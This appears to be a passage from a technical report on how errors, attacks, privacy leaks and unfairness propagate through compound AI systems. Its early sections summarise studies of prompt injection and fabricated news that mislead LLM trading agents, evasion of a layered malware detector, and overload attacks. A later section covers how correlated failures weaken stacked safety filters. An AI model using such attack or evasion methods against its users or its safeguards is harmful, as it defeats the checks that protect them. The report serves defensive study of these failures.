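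A third system in that study may have resisted manipulation partly because its final reviewer, which combines the other reviews, never receives the manipulated text. Other explanations are possible, but this one suggests a use for narrow interfaces, which earlier looked purely harmful because they discard information. They can keep injected instructions from reaching later components, though they can still pass on false facts. The hospital's ensemble, for example, can't follow injected instructions, but it uses every field as if it were correct.

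False facts may be a harder problem than inputs that try to command the system. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested a language model that traded shares in a simulation, using 10,000 decisions about 15 stocks. Fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for commands. The fabricated stories relied on signs of credibility that real news also has, so a filter that looks only at the content can't separate the two. The study recommends checking where a story came from and limiting the size of any trade that depends on it. It also recommends that researchers report success rates together with the share of real news that a defence would block.

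Some evidence of tampering in a document is lost before the model reads it. Systems often flatten a file into plain text, which removes the layout, fonts and other structure that might show why a passage is suspect (*CrackedPDFs*, 2026). Khodayari and Acharya (2026) measured the effect of this loss in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instructions aimed at language models, most of them copies of a few templates. Smaller models followed these instructions up to 8% of the time when they received plain text, and less often when the input kept its structure. A check therefore fits best before text extraction. *PhantomLint* (2025), a tool that looks for text hidden from human readers, runs at that point and has a very low reported rate of false alarms.

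The hospital's ensemble receives each field without even the text it came from, so a 1 from a nurse's observation is identical to a 1 from a planted sentence.

A system that saves money by letting a small classifier route requests may be giving that decision to the component that is easiest to fool. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tested ways of recognising mathematics problems reworded to resemble programming tasks, at three levels of disguise. GPT-5, asked directly, was right 98%, 98% and 64% of the time. The better of two small trained networks, which classified a language model's internal activations, was right 62%, 1% and 0.2% of the time. A method without training was right 92%, 81% and 0% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 is a stronger model than the open model whose activations the small networks classified.

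In the résumé, review and trading studies, the language model itself gives the verdict or makes the trade. The studies measure how often the language model fails, but not how much a downstream classical model would reduce or amplify that failure.

### A malware detector with three levels

The most detailed study of an attack on a whole compound system comes from computer security. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a detector called OBELISK, modelled on what is publicly known about commercial antivirus products. A program passes through up to three levels:

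- *Signatures* compare the file with 236 patterns from known malware and with a list of known harmless files.
- A *tree ensemble* estimates the probability of malware from the file's structure and contents, without running it.
- A *transformer* reads a report of what the program did when an emulator ran it.

The second and third levels are classical components. The transformer only classifies reports, so the system contains no generative language model.

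Checking signatures takes hundredths of a second per program, while the emulator takes about eight seconds. The standard version blocks programs that the tree ensemble classifies as malicious and sends the rest to the emulator. The faster versions use two thresholds on the tree ensemble's estimated probability of malware. They pass a program as harmless if the probability is at or below a small value δ, block it if the probability is at or above 1 − δ, and send only programs in between to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tried 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, in three families of systems, which makes 37 configurations including the standard version.

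| Version | Programs used to train the tree ensemble | Reports used to train the transformer | Programs that reach the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100,212 | 67,611 | All those not yet blocked or recognised as harmless |
| Family 1 | 100,212 | 67,611 | Uncertain cases |
| Family 2 | 79,319 | 67,611 | Uncertain cases |
| Family 3 | 79,319 | 59,461 down to 3,373 | Uncertain cases |

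Early filtering seemed to work very well on ordinary test programs. The standard version took at least four seconds per program on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. The family 3 system with the highest δ was the fastest to train and still caught about 96% of malware with about 1% false alarms. Accuracy tended to rise with δ because the transformer was the less accurate of the two learned models and made fewer decisions when δ was high.

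The results changed under attack. Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malware files without changing their behaviour. They considered four attackers: one who knows nothing about the system's internals, one who knows the signatures, one who knows the tree ensemble, and one who knows both. They counted a file as evading detection if any of the attacker's altered versions did.

In the standard version, the signature level, a simple list of patterns, stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did. Knowing the tree ensemble made no such difference at this level. Even with a perfect copy of the ensemble, an attacker who didn't know the signatures had most files stopped. Testing the robustness of the ensemble alone would therefore have made the system look weaker than it was, but it would have looked too strong if the signatures had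 been tested as though they were secret.

Early filtering made the system less robust. The standard version was the most robust against nearly every attacker, and family 3 was the least. The filtered systems were most robust at intermediate values of δ. At the best of these values, family 3 caught on average less than 10% fewer attacks than the standard version. At the highest δ, an attacker only had to get the tree ensemble to classify a file as harmless, and the file would never reach the third level. The third level, trained on only 3,373 reports, would have helped little, since it stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two.

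Ponte and colleagues conclude that the robustness of a compound system "is not the sum of the robustness of its levels". Their results also show that system tests can miss weaknesses. The fastest family 3 system passed a test on ordinary programs, and its weakness appeared only when the test included someone trying to get past the system.

The study probably overstates the robustness of all 37 systems. Ponte and colleagues ran no end-to-end attack, because each attempt would have had to wait for the emulator. They attacked the first levels, then ran the resulting files through the full system. They did not attack the transformer directly, for lack of usable tools. They also excluded programs that crashed during processing, which a real product would have to handle.

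### Inputs that overload the system

Ponte and colleagues noticed that attacks that got past the first two levels slowed the system down even when the third level caught them, because each one triggered the emulator. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied inputs designed to slow a system down by making it do too much work. Any wrong answers these inputs cause are only a means of creating that extra work.

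The total computation a component uses is the computation per call multiplied by the number of calls, and upstream components determine that number. In one of the traffic-monitoring systems studied, a detector finds objects in an image and sends people to a face recogniser and cars to a number-plate reader. The plate reader needs about 32 times as much computation per call. If the detector reports hundreds of cars that aren't there, the plate reader processes every one of them. Testing the speed of each component separately would not reveal the problem, because none of them has become slower per call.

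Li and colleagues compared attacks that took account of these paths with earlier ones aimed only at the detector. Across five systems, the attacks that took account of the paths multiplied computation by 329 to 2,407, while the earlier attacks never multiplied it by more than 117. When attackers knew less about the target, the increase was 3.6-fold to 58-fold. The five systems used untrained models, which is acceptable for measuring computation but makes the exact multiples doubtful.

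Two of the five systems ended in a large language model, and an operator who watched only their response times might have missed the attack. Computation rose 870-fold and 622-fold, but the systems took only 2.0 and 4.9 times as long to respond. The language model already accounted for most of the waiting time, and it received a summary of limited size however many objects the detector reported. The 870-fold figure seems to leave out the language model's computation, since the normal total of 3.25 billion operations is too small to include it. Including it would make the increase much smaller.

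Li and colleagues also built a traffic system from fully trained models. Ten ordinary images led to 6 calls to the plate reader, while ten altered images led to 9,315 and cut throughput from 0.578 images per second to 0.006. Throughput still fell by about half when only one image in a hundred was altered.

The standard protection is a queue of limited length that discards whatever doesn't fit. It restored throughput to between 50% and 69% of normal, but did so by discarding about 96% of the detections. The queue would discard detections of real cars along with imaginary ones, and an operator watching throughput would see a recovery. Li and colleagues suggest limiting the work that each path may receive and watching for unusual shifts between paths, but they haven't tested either.

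The danger is greatest where one input can create many pieces of work. The hospital is less exposed, because each patient can trigger at most one draft of advice. A cascade also limits how much extra work an attacker can create. Sada and colleagues' first classifier passed on 24% of news articles, so someone who made its predictions uncertain for every article could raise the number of expensive calls only about fourfold.

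### A privacy guarantee that an earlier step undoes

A component's guarantee can be mathematically sound and still fail in the assembled system. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, give a clear example with *differential privacy*, a guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any one record in its training data. Let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A training method A is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E:

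P(A(S) in E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) in E) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for exceptions, unrelated to the malware threshold. A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, including a person's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. Training methods achieve this by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise.

Builders often remove near-duplicates from the data first, which seems as if it should help privacy, since models memorise repeated records more readily. But it breaks the guarantee:

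1. The proof covers two datasets that differ in one record at the moment when training starts.
2. Deduplication runs earlier, and whether it keeps a record depends on which other records are present.
3. Suppose the collected data contains 256 records that all resemble Alice's record but don't resemble one another closely enough to count as duplicates. Without Alice's record, all 256 stay. With it, they form one group of duplicates, and deduplication removes nearly all of them.
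4. Adding one person to the collected data has therefore changed about 256 records in the data that reaches training. The noise was only enough to hide one.
5. Anyone who can tell whether the 256 records influenced the model can infer whether Alice's record was there.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. When the training method's stated ε was 1, 1.5 and 3, the true values for the whole system were at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. An ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, while an ε of 7.5 allows about 1,800. The theorem about training remains true, but it applies to the dataset after earlier processing, not to the data as collected. The hospital's proof about small changes to a 0-or-1 field failed for a similar reason, because an earlier step had turned a small change into a large one.

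They still recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in the data is worse for privacy in practice. Other protective filters can leak information too. A filter that stops a model from repeating its training data reveals something about that data through what it blocks, and a filter that rejects suspicious repeated queries can reveal what other users have asked. *Curation Leaks* (2026) later found that methods for selecting training data can reveal which records guided the selection, at every stage from the first scores to the final model.

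Analysing the whole pipeline can repair the guarantee. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, measure how many records a preparatory step can alter when one record changes, and how much it can change each one. They combine this with the training method's sensitivity to such changes. How much the guarantee weakens depends on the step. For a simple method that adds noise to a computed result, filling in 100 missing values out of 1,000 with the average raises ε from 1 to about 1.22. Deduplication raises it to 7 if no group of near-duplicates has more than three members, and to over 500 for a group as large as the one in the example.

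So the repair works for well-behaved data but fails for the arrangement that Debenedetti and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues address this by letting the system stop without producing a model when the data looks too unusual. The decision to stop must also be differentially private, because otherwise it could reveal that Alice's record was in the data.

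## Do fair components make a fair system?

A system can be unfair even when its components are fair, or produce equal results when they are not. Testing the components separately therefore can't show whether the whole system is fair, although in at least one large production system, making every component fairer removed most of the unfairness in the final output.

*Individual fairness* requires similar people to have similar chances. Somebody has to define a distance D(u, v), from 0 to 1, for how much two people differ in ways that matter to the decision. If p(u) and p(v) are their chances of a favourable decision, fairness requires:

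|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

The distance between two patients with the same need for a carer is 0, so they must have the same chance of getting one. This protects each individual, but people may not agree on how to measure the distance.

*Equal opportunity* instead compares groups, and requires the system to approve the same share of qualified people in each. If the qualified people are the patients who need a carer, sensitivity must be equal across groups. Equal opportunity is easier to measure, but it allows a system to treat individuals within a group arbitrarily.

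### Equal stages, unequal totals

Suppose the hospital offers a free carer to patients who pass two checks. A language model searches the notes for signs of need, and a classical model estimates risk from laboratory results and past admissions. In both group A and group B, each check, tested alone, passes 80% of the patients who need a carer.

In group A, the two checks make unrelated mistakes, so the second passes 80% of the 80% who passed the first. In group B, both checks fail on the same patients, perhaps people who rarely see a doctor and have thin records. Here is the outcome for 100 patients in each group who need a carer:

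| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the language model's check | 80 | 80 |
| Pass the classical model's check | 80 | 80 |
| Pass both | 64 | 80 |
| Pass at least one | 96 | 80 |

Group A does worse if the hospital requires both checks, and group B does worse if it requires only one. Testing each component separately can't reveal either gap, because it leaves out how the errors overlap and the rule that combines the checks.

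*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of hiring to show that a pipeline may be unfair even if each stage satisfies an approximate version of equal opportunity. The problem can be worse for individual fairness. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies pipelines in which people drop out and later decisions depend on who remains. Two stages that are each fair can then be arbitrarily unfair together, and a naive audit won't find the problem. The designers of the stages have to coordinate to some extent, although the paper gives constructions that leave the later stages some freedom.

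### Unequal stages, equal totals

Now suppose that each check favours a different group, and that the errors are independent in both:

| Share of patients who need a carer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the language model's check | 90% | 60% |
| Pass the classical model's check | 60% | 90% |
| Pass both | 54% | 54% |
| Pass both after a repair to the classical model | 81% | 54% |

Both checks fail the equal opportunity test, but the system passes it. If the checks only affect who gets a carer, there is a good case for calling the system fair, since patients who need a carer are equally likely to get one in either group. The case is weaker if each check has consequences of its own. For example, if everyone who passes the language model's check also gets a call from a nurse, group B gets fewer calls.

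The balance is also fragile. If a supplier repairs the classical model so that it passes 90% of both groups, group A's total rises to 81% while group B's stays at 54%. Making the component fair therefore makes the system unfair, a fairness version of non-monotonic error. The equal totals are fair while they last, but a certificate based on them would have to prohibit repairs to either check.

### Dwork and Ilvento's results

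*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the general study of these problems. It covers tasks that compete for the same person, decisions joined by logical rules such as "both" or "at least one", and selections in which one person's result affects another's.

In the simplest form of their proof for competing tasks, a web page has room for one advertisement. A seller of household goods and an employer each decide at random whether to bid for a visitor, and the seller wins if both bid.

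1. Take two people who are equally suited to the job. To be fair, the employer must bid for both with the same probability, q.
2. The two differ in their interest in household goods, so the seller may fairly bid for them with different probabilities, p(u) and p(v).
3. A person sees the job advertisement only if the employer bids and the seller doesn't, which has probability (1 − p) × q.
4. The two people's chances of seeing it therefore differ by (p(v) − p(u)) × q. This isn't zero, although fairness requires it to be.

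For example, the seller might bid 80% of the time for one person and 20% for the other, while the employer bids 50% of the time for both. If the seller wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the second sees it 40% of the time. Dwork and Ilvento extend the proof to every rule for breaking ties, showing that under each rule some pair of fair classifiers becomes unfair when they compete.

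Combining stages with a logical rule can also widen a permitted gap between two people. Suppose their chances of passing are 0.9 and 0.5 at each of two independent stages, and their distance under the fairness metric is 0.4, so the gap at each stage is the largest allowed. If they must pass both stages, their chances become 0.81 and 0.25, a gap of 0.56. In general, if p(u) and p(v) are their chances at each stage, requiring both passes multiplies the gap by p(u) + p(v), and requiring only one multiplies it by 2 − p(u) − p(v). One of these rules therefore widens the gap unless the two chances add up to 1.

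The stages may also judge similarity differently. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a university admits ten students with the same academic qualifications, and the aid office gives each the same chance of full funding. Both offices seem fair, but students without family money can attend only if they get the funding, while those with it can attend either way.

Some constructions do preserve fairness. *RandomizeThenClassify* picks a task at random, with the same odds for everyone, and runs only that task's classifier. With even odds, both people in the advertising example would see the job advertisement 25% of the time, but the page would show fewer advertisements overall. For choosing a fixed number of people, *PermuteThenClassify* puts the candidates in random order and applies a fair classifier until it has filled the places. If the classifier selects too few people, the remaining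 places go to those at the end of the list. Any later step that uses only a fair classifier's output also preserves fairness. The hospital's ensemble doesn't meet this condition, because it combines the extractor's fields with age and laboratory results.

Dwork and Ilvento warn that group measures can give false alarms when components combine. Suppose everyone qualified in one group has a 75% chance at each of two colleges, while in another group half have a 100% chance and half have 50%. The averages are equal. But the chance of getting into at least one college is 93.75% in the uniform group and averages 87.5% in the mixed one. The measure now reports a gap, although everyone's chances have moved closer together. (If students had to pass both stages, the averages would be about 56% and 62.5%. Varied chances within a group make errors overlap, as they did in group B of the first example.)

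A fairness measure that compares groups can miss unfairness within a group. Suppose sellers of household goods outbid an employer for advertising space shown to new mothers, so women see fewer job advertisements than men. The employer responds by bidding more to reach all women. This can make the averages for women and men equal by reaching more women without children, while new mothers still see hardly any job advertisements. The employer may not notice, because the law may prevent it from collecting data on who is a parent.

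### When fairness carries over

These results show what can go wrong, but not what usually happens. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) examines both questions for recommenders, which often multiply scores from several classical components. Its first example ranks four books by predicted clicks times predicted rating. One book by a non-white author scores 0.1 for clicks and 0.4 for rating, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.1. One book by a white author scores 0.2 for clicks and 0.3 for rating, and the other scores 0.3 and 0.2. On either score alone, the books by non-white authors rank first and last, with the books by white authors in between. But the products are 0.04 for both books by non-white authors and 0.06 for both books by white authors, so the books by white authors take the top two places.

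The paper also proves that fair components make a fair system under certain conditions. For instance, if each component's scores have the same median in both groups, and all the distributions are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, then the combined scores also have the same median in both groups. This is because the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

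Wang, Thain and colleagues then studied a large production recommender with three components, one predicting clicks and two predicting satisfaction. They compared pairs of items, one from each group, where the user had clicked one of the two. The system ranked the clicked item higher 58.6% of the time when it came from one group and 74.1% of the time when it came from the other, a gap of 15.5 percentage points.

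Simulated repairs to a single component left a gap of 7 to 13 points, while repairs to all three left about 2. A gap of 2.2 points remained even when each component's own gap was zero. Similarly, retraining one component left a gap of 6.7 to 8.8 points, and retraining all three left 1.3. The system's scores were mostly correlated with each other, which probably helped. In artificial data where one group's two scores tended to offset each other, a rougher correction left a larger gap when applied to both components (0.39) than when applied to only one (0.15).

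Working on each component separately can be a good way to improve fairness, but someone still has to measure the fairness of the whole system. The early stages also need monitoring. *From Models to Systems* (2024) points out that in recommenders, the stage that selects candidates can be largely disconnected from the goal of the final ranking.

### When the language model misreads one group more often

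A classical model treats extraction errors as ordinary data. Suppose a hospital's patients include 500 who speak the staff's language and 500 who need an interpreter. In each group, 50 have no help at home. The extractor never flags a patient who has help, but it finds 45 of the 50 patients without help in the first group and only 30 of the 50 in the second, where the notes are shorter.

The ensemble can treat both groups the same and still pass this difference on. It scores every flagged patient at 0.50 and everyone else at about 0.11, whatever their language. It would show no gap on checked fields, but with the real fields it gives a low score to 5 patients without help in one group and 20 in the other. Adding interpreter need as an input would hardly help, because the ensemble could only raise the score of all 470 unflagged patients who need an interpreter to about 0.12.

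*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) reports such errors in language models' labels for interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. The researchers compared labels from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models with sociologists' labels for 789 of the interviews, and tested whether the models' errors were related to traits such as refugee status, sex and education.

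For many of the 19 labels, the language models' errors were related to personal traits. In the sociologists' labels, low educational ambitions were significantly more common among refugees than among hosts. ChatGPT's labels showed the opposite, though the difference was not significant. They also suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' labels did not support. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels were more accurate, and their errors were related to personal traits for only one of the 19 labels. The language models are now old and worked from machine translations, so the study is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how common it is today.

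Newer evidence is mixed, and a language model can reduce this kind of bias. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) examines ways of inferring American voters' race from their names. An established method, BISG, also uses the racial makeup of the voter's area, which ties its errors to where people live. Language models nearly halved this link for Black voters in three states but helped less for other groups. A mixed system gave the most accurate estimate of the racial gap in party membership. It trained a logistic classifier on a language model's labels, then used a statistical method to correct the estimate.

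Two studies of subjective labelling found little difference in how well language models agreed with different groups of annotators. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models on four tasks and found no clear lean towards annotators of any gender, race or level of education. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found fairly similar error rates across groups on three datasets, and none of its 21 tests for a difference remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest gap was on one dataset, where the model disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. Both studies compared groups of people who labelled the texts, not groups of people described in them, so they provide little evidence on whether an extractor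 misreads some patients' notes more often.

Missing answers can cause bias too. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) predicts that language models asked to classify people by name will refuse more often for ambiguous names and for some groups. If a hospital dropped every patient for whom the model gave no answer, it could lose more patients from one group than another. Changing the model may change this pattern, as it did with the errors that Yang and Wang studied.

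### Does bias in a pretrained model predict bias in the result?

Builders can test a language model for stereotypes before using it, for example by checking whether it associates surgeons with men. Such a component test is useful only if it predicts what the finished system will do. The evidence on whether it does depends partly on how the builder adapts the model.

When a model is *fine-tuned*, or trained further on the final task, the new data can matter more. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to recognise people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they altered its stereotypes by adding noise or applying a method for removing bias, but this hardly changed the bias of the finished classifiers. However strongly they applied the method, the classifier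 was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

Across occupations, bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias afterwards (0.43). But the share of women in each occupation's training biographies explained most of this link, probably because the same cultural patterns appear in both sets of data. Rebalancing the biographies alone didn't remove the bias. More encouragingly, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that when bias is reduced in advance, through an extra round of training on a related task, the benefit can carry over to later tasks.

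Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so more of the original bias may persist. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked four models which of two workers a pronoun referred to. The correlation between occupational gender bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94, but the amount of bias could still change. For Llama 3 8B, prompting reduced the bias from 28% to 7% in sentences with only one correct answer, while in ambiguous sentences it stayed at almost 50%.

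Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a mixed system in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They described people in words, had a language model turn each description into a list of numbers, and gave those numbers to a logistic regression that predicted employment, income or credit risk. They then retrained the language model to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often struggles to repay a loan, and repeated the test.

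The gender gap in the final predictions narrowed in 24 of 27 comparisons across three small models, three datasets and three measures of fairness. All three exceptions involved one model on the credit data. But most of the improvements were much smaller than the change in the language model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the probabilities of the two answers fell by about 90%, from 0.56 to 0.06, while the gap in error rates on the employment task fell by only 4%, from 0.268 to 0.258. A logistic regression on the original columns had a gap of 0.612, so using the language model at all had made a bigger difference.

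Current models may encode a stereotype without it affecting their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames. Seven associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than common ones. The models then scored invented applicants, identical except for their names, for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. For five models, any advantage for elite names was too small to matter by a standard set in advance. The other three showed no consistent advantage, although their results were less certain.

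Models with stronger associations weren't reliably more biased in their decisions (the correlation was 0.20), but eight models are too few to rule out a link. The applicants' profiles also contained plenty of relevant evidence. Together with the results on ambiguous sentences, this suggests that stereotypes matter most when a model has little other evidence, so a fairness test should include patients whose notes contain little information.

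### When a biased score enters the prompt

A language model that receives a biased score could repeat the bias, soften it or justify it. In the interpreter example, the second language model can't soften the worst errors because the 20 missed patients score about 0.11, far below the threshold, and it never receives their cases. If the hospital sent it every patient's score and notes, it might detect that someone lives alone and recommend a visit despite the low score. But this would require informative notes, and the group that the extractor misreads may have the least informative ones.

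Language models tend to follow classifiers, so there is a serious risk that they will repeat a classifier's wrong scores. Justifying a wrong score could do more harm, because invented reasons, like those that models gave for the broken calculator's answers, can make the score more persuasive. A nurse who might question a score of 0.11 on its own could be less likely to question it when it comes with a paragraph about the patient's stable condition.

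The way the hospital asks for advice may itself introduce bias. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) had language models judge competing appeals for money. The models favoured claimants from ethnic minorities when they rated each appeal separately, but penalised some groups when they ranked appeals side by side. The appeals came without a classifier's score, so the study doesn't show how models handle a biased score. But it suggests that the hospital could change which group benefits by asking for a ranked list instead of advice on one patient at a time, even with the same models and scores.

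The hospital could test how its language model handles a biased score by running the same notes twice, once with a score of 0.50 and once with 0.35, both high enough to pass the gate. If the lower score makes visits less likely, the model is passing on at least part of the bias. Repeating the comparison with only the patient's language changed would show whether the model corrects the score equally well for both groups.

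## What do separate error rates say about the system's error rate?

If two components each fail on 5% of cases, the system's failure rate could be anything from 0% to 10%, or higher if the components don't work well together. The rate depends on whether one failure is enough to break the system and on how often both components fail on the same case, which separate tests can't measure.

### When one failure is enough, and when it takes two

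In a *series* design, the failure of any component breaks the system. Take 10,000 cases in which each component fails 500 times. If both fail on the same 500 cases, the system fails on 5% of cases. If they never fail on the same case, it fails on 10%. For any number of components:

largest single rate ≤ system's failure rate ≤ sum of the rates

If the failures are independent, meaning that one component's failure doesn't change the probability of the other's, the rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

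In a *redundant* design, the system fails only if both components fail. For example, a language model should decline dangerous requests, and a filter should block its answer if it doesn't. If each component fails 5% of the time, the system fails between 0% and 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

| Cases where both fail, of 10,000 | Series design fails | Redundant design fails |
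|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 (10%) | 0 |
| 25 (independent) | 975 (9.75%) | 25 (0.25%) |
| 250 | 750 (7.5%) | 250 (2.5%) |
| 500 | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |

The two designs' failures always add up to 1,000, so each extra shared failure saves the series design one failure and costs the redundant design one. (This is why overlapping errors helped group B when the hospital required both checks and hurt it when only one was required.)

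Assuming independence is therefore fairly safe for a series design, where the true rate can exceed 9.75% only slightly. For a redundant design, the same assumption can understate the risk twentyfold, and the possible understatement grows as the components improve. If each component has an error rate of 0.1%, assuming independence gives one failure in a million cases, but the true rate could be one in a thousand. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this to safety techniques, where stacking adds no protection if the techniques' failures are perfectly correlated.

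### What the bounds take for granted

The sum of the components' error rates is a valid upper bound on the system's error rate only if every system failure includes at least one error that the component tests would count. A mismatch between what one component outputs and what the next expects breaks this condition. Suppose the hospital asks its extractor for the number of admissions in the past year, and the extractor is right for every patient. The tree ensemble also makes no errors on its test, but in the test records the same field counts all past admissions. Both error rates are zero, so their sum is zero, yet the assembled system will underestimate the risk of patients who had many admissions before the past year. The chains of mathematics calls that Bu and colleagues studied lost accuracy in a similar way.

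A system's error rate can also be lower than that of its worst component, because a wrong field doesn't always change the advice. If the extractor misses "no help at home" for a patient whose laboratory results already produce a high score, a nurse may still call the patient.

The rates must also be measured on the inputs that each component receives in the system. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. One check, a list of 174 hand-written rules, missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that its developers had used to tune or extend the rules. It missed 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas that the rules didn't target.

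In a redundant design, the filter matters only for the dangerous requests that the model failed to decline. The exact rule, with or without independence, is:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model failed)

Suppose a model fails to decline 5% of dangerous requests, and a filter misses 5% of all dangerous requests. The filter might still miss half of those that get past the model, perhaps because the same wording misleads both. The system would then fail on 2.5% of dangerous requests, instead of the 0.25% expected if the errors were independent. A tester can measure the filter's miss rate on the requests that this particular model failed to decline, but the result depends on the model, so the test has to be repeated whenever the model changes.

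### Splitting cases by whether the upstream part was right

For a chain, a more useful formula divides the cases by whether the upstream component was right:

system failure rate = P(upstream right) × P(system fails, given upstream right) + P(upstream wrong) × P(system fails, given upstream wrong)

Suppose the extractor gets every field right for 92% of patients, and the system gives bad advice to 5% of them. If it also gives bad advice to 60% of the other patients, the total is:

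0.92 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.60 = 0.046 + 0.048 = 9.4%

If it gives bad advice to only 10% of the others, the total is:

0.92 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.046 + 0.008 = 5.4%

Only the 92% comes directly from a separate test. The hospital could approximate the 5% by giving the later components corrected fields. But that test would include all patients, and those whose notes confuse the extractor may also be harder to advise, which would make the estimate too high. To learn whether the last figure is 60% or 10%, the hospital has to run the later components on the extractor's real mistakes. Without that figure, the system's error rate could be anywhere from 4.6% to 12.6%.

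The missing figure also determines how much an upgrade lowers the total error rate. If a new extractor gets 96% of patients right and the other rates stay the same, the total falls from 9.4% to 7.2% in the first case, but only from 5.4% to 5.2% in the second. The other rates may change, though. The ensemble whose score was stuck at 0.30 gave worse predictions for flagged patients after its extractor improved.

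### Programs that fail together

The best-known test of independence comes from ordinary software. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, assuming that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on 27 programs written separately by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each had passed 200 test cases before entering the experiment.

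In a million further tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Based on their separate failure rates, this would have happened in only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points may be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately go wrong in the same places. They also warn that one small problem isn't enough to draw conclusions about all software, and that the result doesn't make voting useless.

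*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents wrote 69 versions in three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial screen. Two or more versions failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped, since a single version failed 387 times on average and a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. With independent failures, the average group would have failed less than once.

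Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically, in work that Ron and colleagues review, that shared difficulty can cause this pattern even if the versions have no other connection. Suppose that 90% of cases are so easy that no component fails, and that each component fails on a random half of the rest. Each then has an error rate of 5%. Two of them fail together on 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2.5% of cases, ten times the 0.25% that comes from multiplying their error rates. Keeping the builders apart more carefully would not change this.

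### Language models that fail together

Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

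9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

By the same formula, an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, because the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the majority view of 100 people was treated as the right answer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar result with ten other judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family or prompt style didn't explain the shared errors.

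Some systems compare two models' answers and raise an alarm if they differ. When both models are wrong, the alarm works only if their wrong answers differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

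Recent frontier models also make many of the same errors. In *FinGREAT* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 financial passages, and 27 of those passages were the same. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the study, so at least one model was right on nearly every passage, but a builder without the answers wouldn't know which one.

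### Pairing a language model with a classical model

Builders might hope that a classical model makes different mistakes because it works differently. Few studies have measured this, and their results vary.

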